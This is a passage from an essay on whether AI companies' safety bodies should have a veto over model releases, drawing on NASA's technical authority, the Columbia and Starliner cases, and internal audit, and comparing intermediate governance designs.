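A veto might not have stopped this launch. O'Connor and Scolese accepted Griffin's decision because they saw a threat to the vehicle but not to the crew, who could wait on the station for a rescue flight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch*. They could vote no and still accept the launch because their votes didn't block it. With a veto, each would have had to decide whether the objection justified grounding the shuttle, and might have voted yes.

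The authority NASA ended up with is limited. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* explain that when a programme asks the authority to waive one of the authority's own requirements, the decision is binding, and the programme can comply, withdraw the request or appeal as far as the administrator. On other matters the authority can only dissent, and the programme may generally go ahead "at risk" while more senior people settle the dispute, as long as it tells them first.

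Formal independence also didn't end the pressure. In 2024, thruster failures on Boeing's Starliner capsule left two astronauts on the space station for about nine months. Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator when the investigation report came out in February 2026, said that advocacy for the programme had "exceeded reasonable bounds" (The Space Review). Compliance Podcast Network's *The Starliner, Culture and Compliance* describes staff complaints that colleagues had filtered information and dismissed questions as "too detailed" or "out of scope".

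This supports the claim that programmes underestimate risk, but also shows that creating an authority doesn't guarantee bad news will reach it. The same month, NASA's outside safety panel was still calling for technical authority with enough resources and assured independence from cost and schedule pressure, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (2026).

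### Would a veto suppress findings?

If a critical rating can stop a launch, a product team has a reason to argue for a lower rating or to avoid tests that might produce a critical one. This can happen without anyone lying, as it did with the turbine blades. NASA's managers also came to treat foam strikes as a maintenance issue before Columbia was lost.

How much a drop in reporting under a veto would matter depends on how often executives ignore findings now. Suppose testers report 80% of severe faults and the chief executive stops the launch for half of those. The company then catches 40% of severe faults in time. If a veto stopped every launch with a reported severe fault, the company would catch more as long as testers still reported over 40% of them. But if the chief executive already acted on 90% of reports, the company would be catching 72%, and a fall in reporting from 80% to 70%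 would make the veto harmful. Nobody has published these rates for an AI company.

Companies can reduce the incentive to hide faults by letting the safety body rate findings and set the minimum amount of testing. The Columbia investigators similarly wanted the technical authority to decide what counted as an anomaly. These powers don't help if a tester never reports a fault. NASA told the investigators that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem, but they found that the shuttle programme didn't work that way. Staff may be as reluctant to use a formal power as they are to speak up without one.

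### Accountability, caution and competition

Many executives would object that one person should be accountable for a release. If two parties can each stop a launch, the chief executive may approve a doubtful model, assuming the safety body will catch any real danger, while the safety body assumes the chief executive is responsible for anything it doesn't block. Charlie Precourt, a member of NASA's safety panel, described similar confusion during the Starliner mission, saying that for a long period "risk ownership and the decision-making authority were unclear", as quoted in *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*.

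But responsibility can stay clear under a veto if the chief executive answers for every release and the safety body answers for every launch it blocks or allows. Relying on one accountable person also means relying on that person's judgement under pressure. Harold Gehman, who chaired the Columbia investigation, expected cost and schedule pressure to return within 18 months. He wanted a fixed process for raising problems so that safety wouldn't depend on top managers stepping in (SpaceRef's *Space Station Incident Highlights Need For NASA Reorganization*).

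Another objection is that safety staff don't bear the costs of delay. People will blame them for a disaster but rarely for holding back a harmless model. If they count only a tenth of the $200 million cost of delay in the earlier example, they will stop the launch at a risk of 1 in 5,000 instead of 1 in 500. The delay may also hurt people outside the company, such as patients or security engineers who could have used the model. This problem is serious, but making safety staff responsible for the schedule would defeat the purpose of the veto. It would be better to let the board override them and to have them publish how often they block a launch and what they later learn about the danger.

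The marginal-risk argument also counts against a veto, since competitors may release similar models anyway. This is a reason to let the board lift a veto, but not the chief executive, who is under the most pressure from competitors and so is most likely to find the argument convincing. A blocked release needn't be ruinous. For example, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra and had a successor on sale 50 days later.

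### Designs between advice and a veto

A company that doesn't want a full veto can still make it harder to launch over an objection.

| Design | What happens if the safety body objects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic notice | The board hears of the objection before launch | Directors may not react in time |
| Written override | The chief executive must sign the reasons for going ahead | A confident chief executive will sign |
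| Two signatures | The launch waits until both people agree | The chief executive may choose the other signer |
| Temporary hold | The launch waits, perhaps for 14 days, unless the board ends the hold | A repair may take longer |
| Narrow veto | The safety body can refuse exceptions to written limits | It doesn't cover dangers that nobody anticipated |

Automatic notice and a written override would take very little effort, and they work better together, especially if the launch has to wait two or three days after the board gets the override document. Directors who complained that they learned of OpenAI's safety disputes too late would then have received the objection in time to act on it.

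For catastrophic risks, the evidence supports going as far as the narrow veto. The possible loss is large enough to justify delay even when its probability is low, and a written limit on the veto keeps a cautious panel from blocking ordinary launches. The temporary hold would cover a case like Claude Mythos Preview, where Anthropic saw a danger that its policy didn't address. The case for a veto over all findings is much weaker, mainly because nobody knows how it would affect reporting.

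### Internal audit

An internal audit team checks whether a company's controls work. Schuett (2023) explains in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that the team is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board, usually to its audit committee. Schuett argues that such a team could identify ineffective risk management, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks, and act as a contact for whistleblowers.

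Auditors wouldn't normally block a launch, but they could compare the red team's original ratings with the ones that reached the chief executive, count how often executives overrode an objection, and check whether teams tested less after the company introduced a veto. The board could use those figures to estimate whether the veto led the company to catch more faults than it led teams to hide or miss.

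Schuett acknowledges that audit adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that it works only if auditors can recognise bad practices. Capture is a particular concern because an auditor who relies on executives for information may end up in the same position as NASA's safety staff. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) examines practical choices such as how much technical information auditors should see and how often they should work. Outside auditors may be more independent, but giving them access to a company's models creates a security risk. Frequent audits stay relevant as models change but take more staff time. If a company released a new model every two months, an annual audit would reach the board about five releases after some of the decisions it examined.
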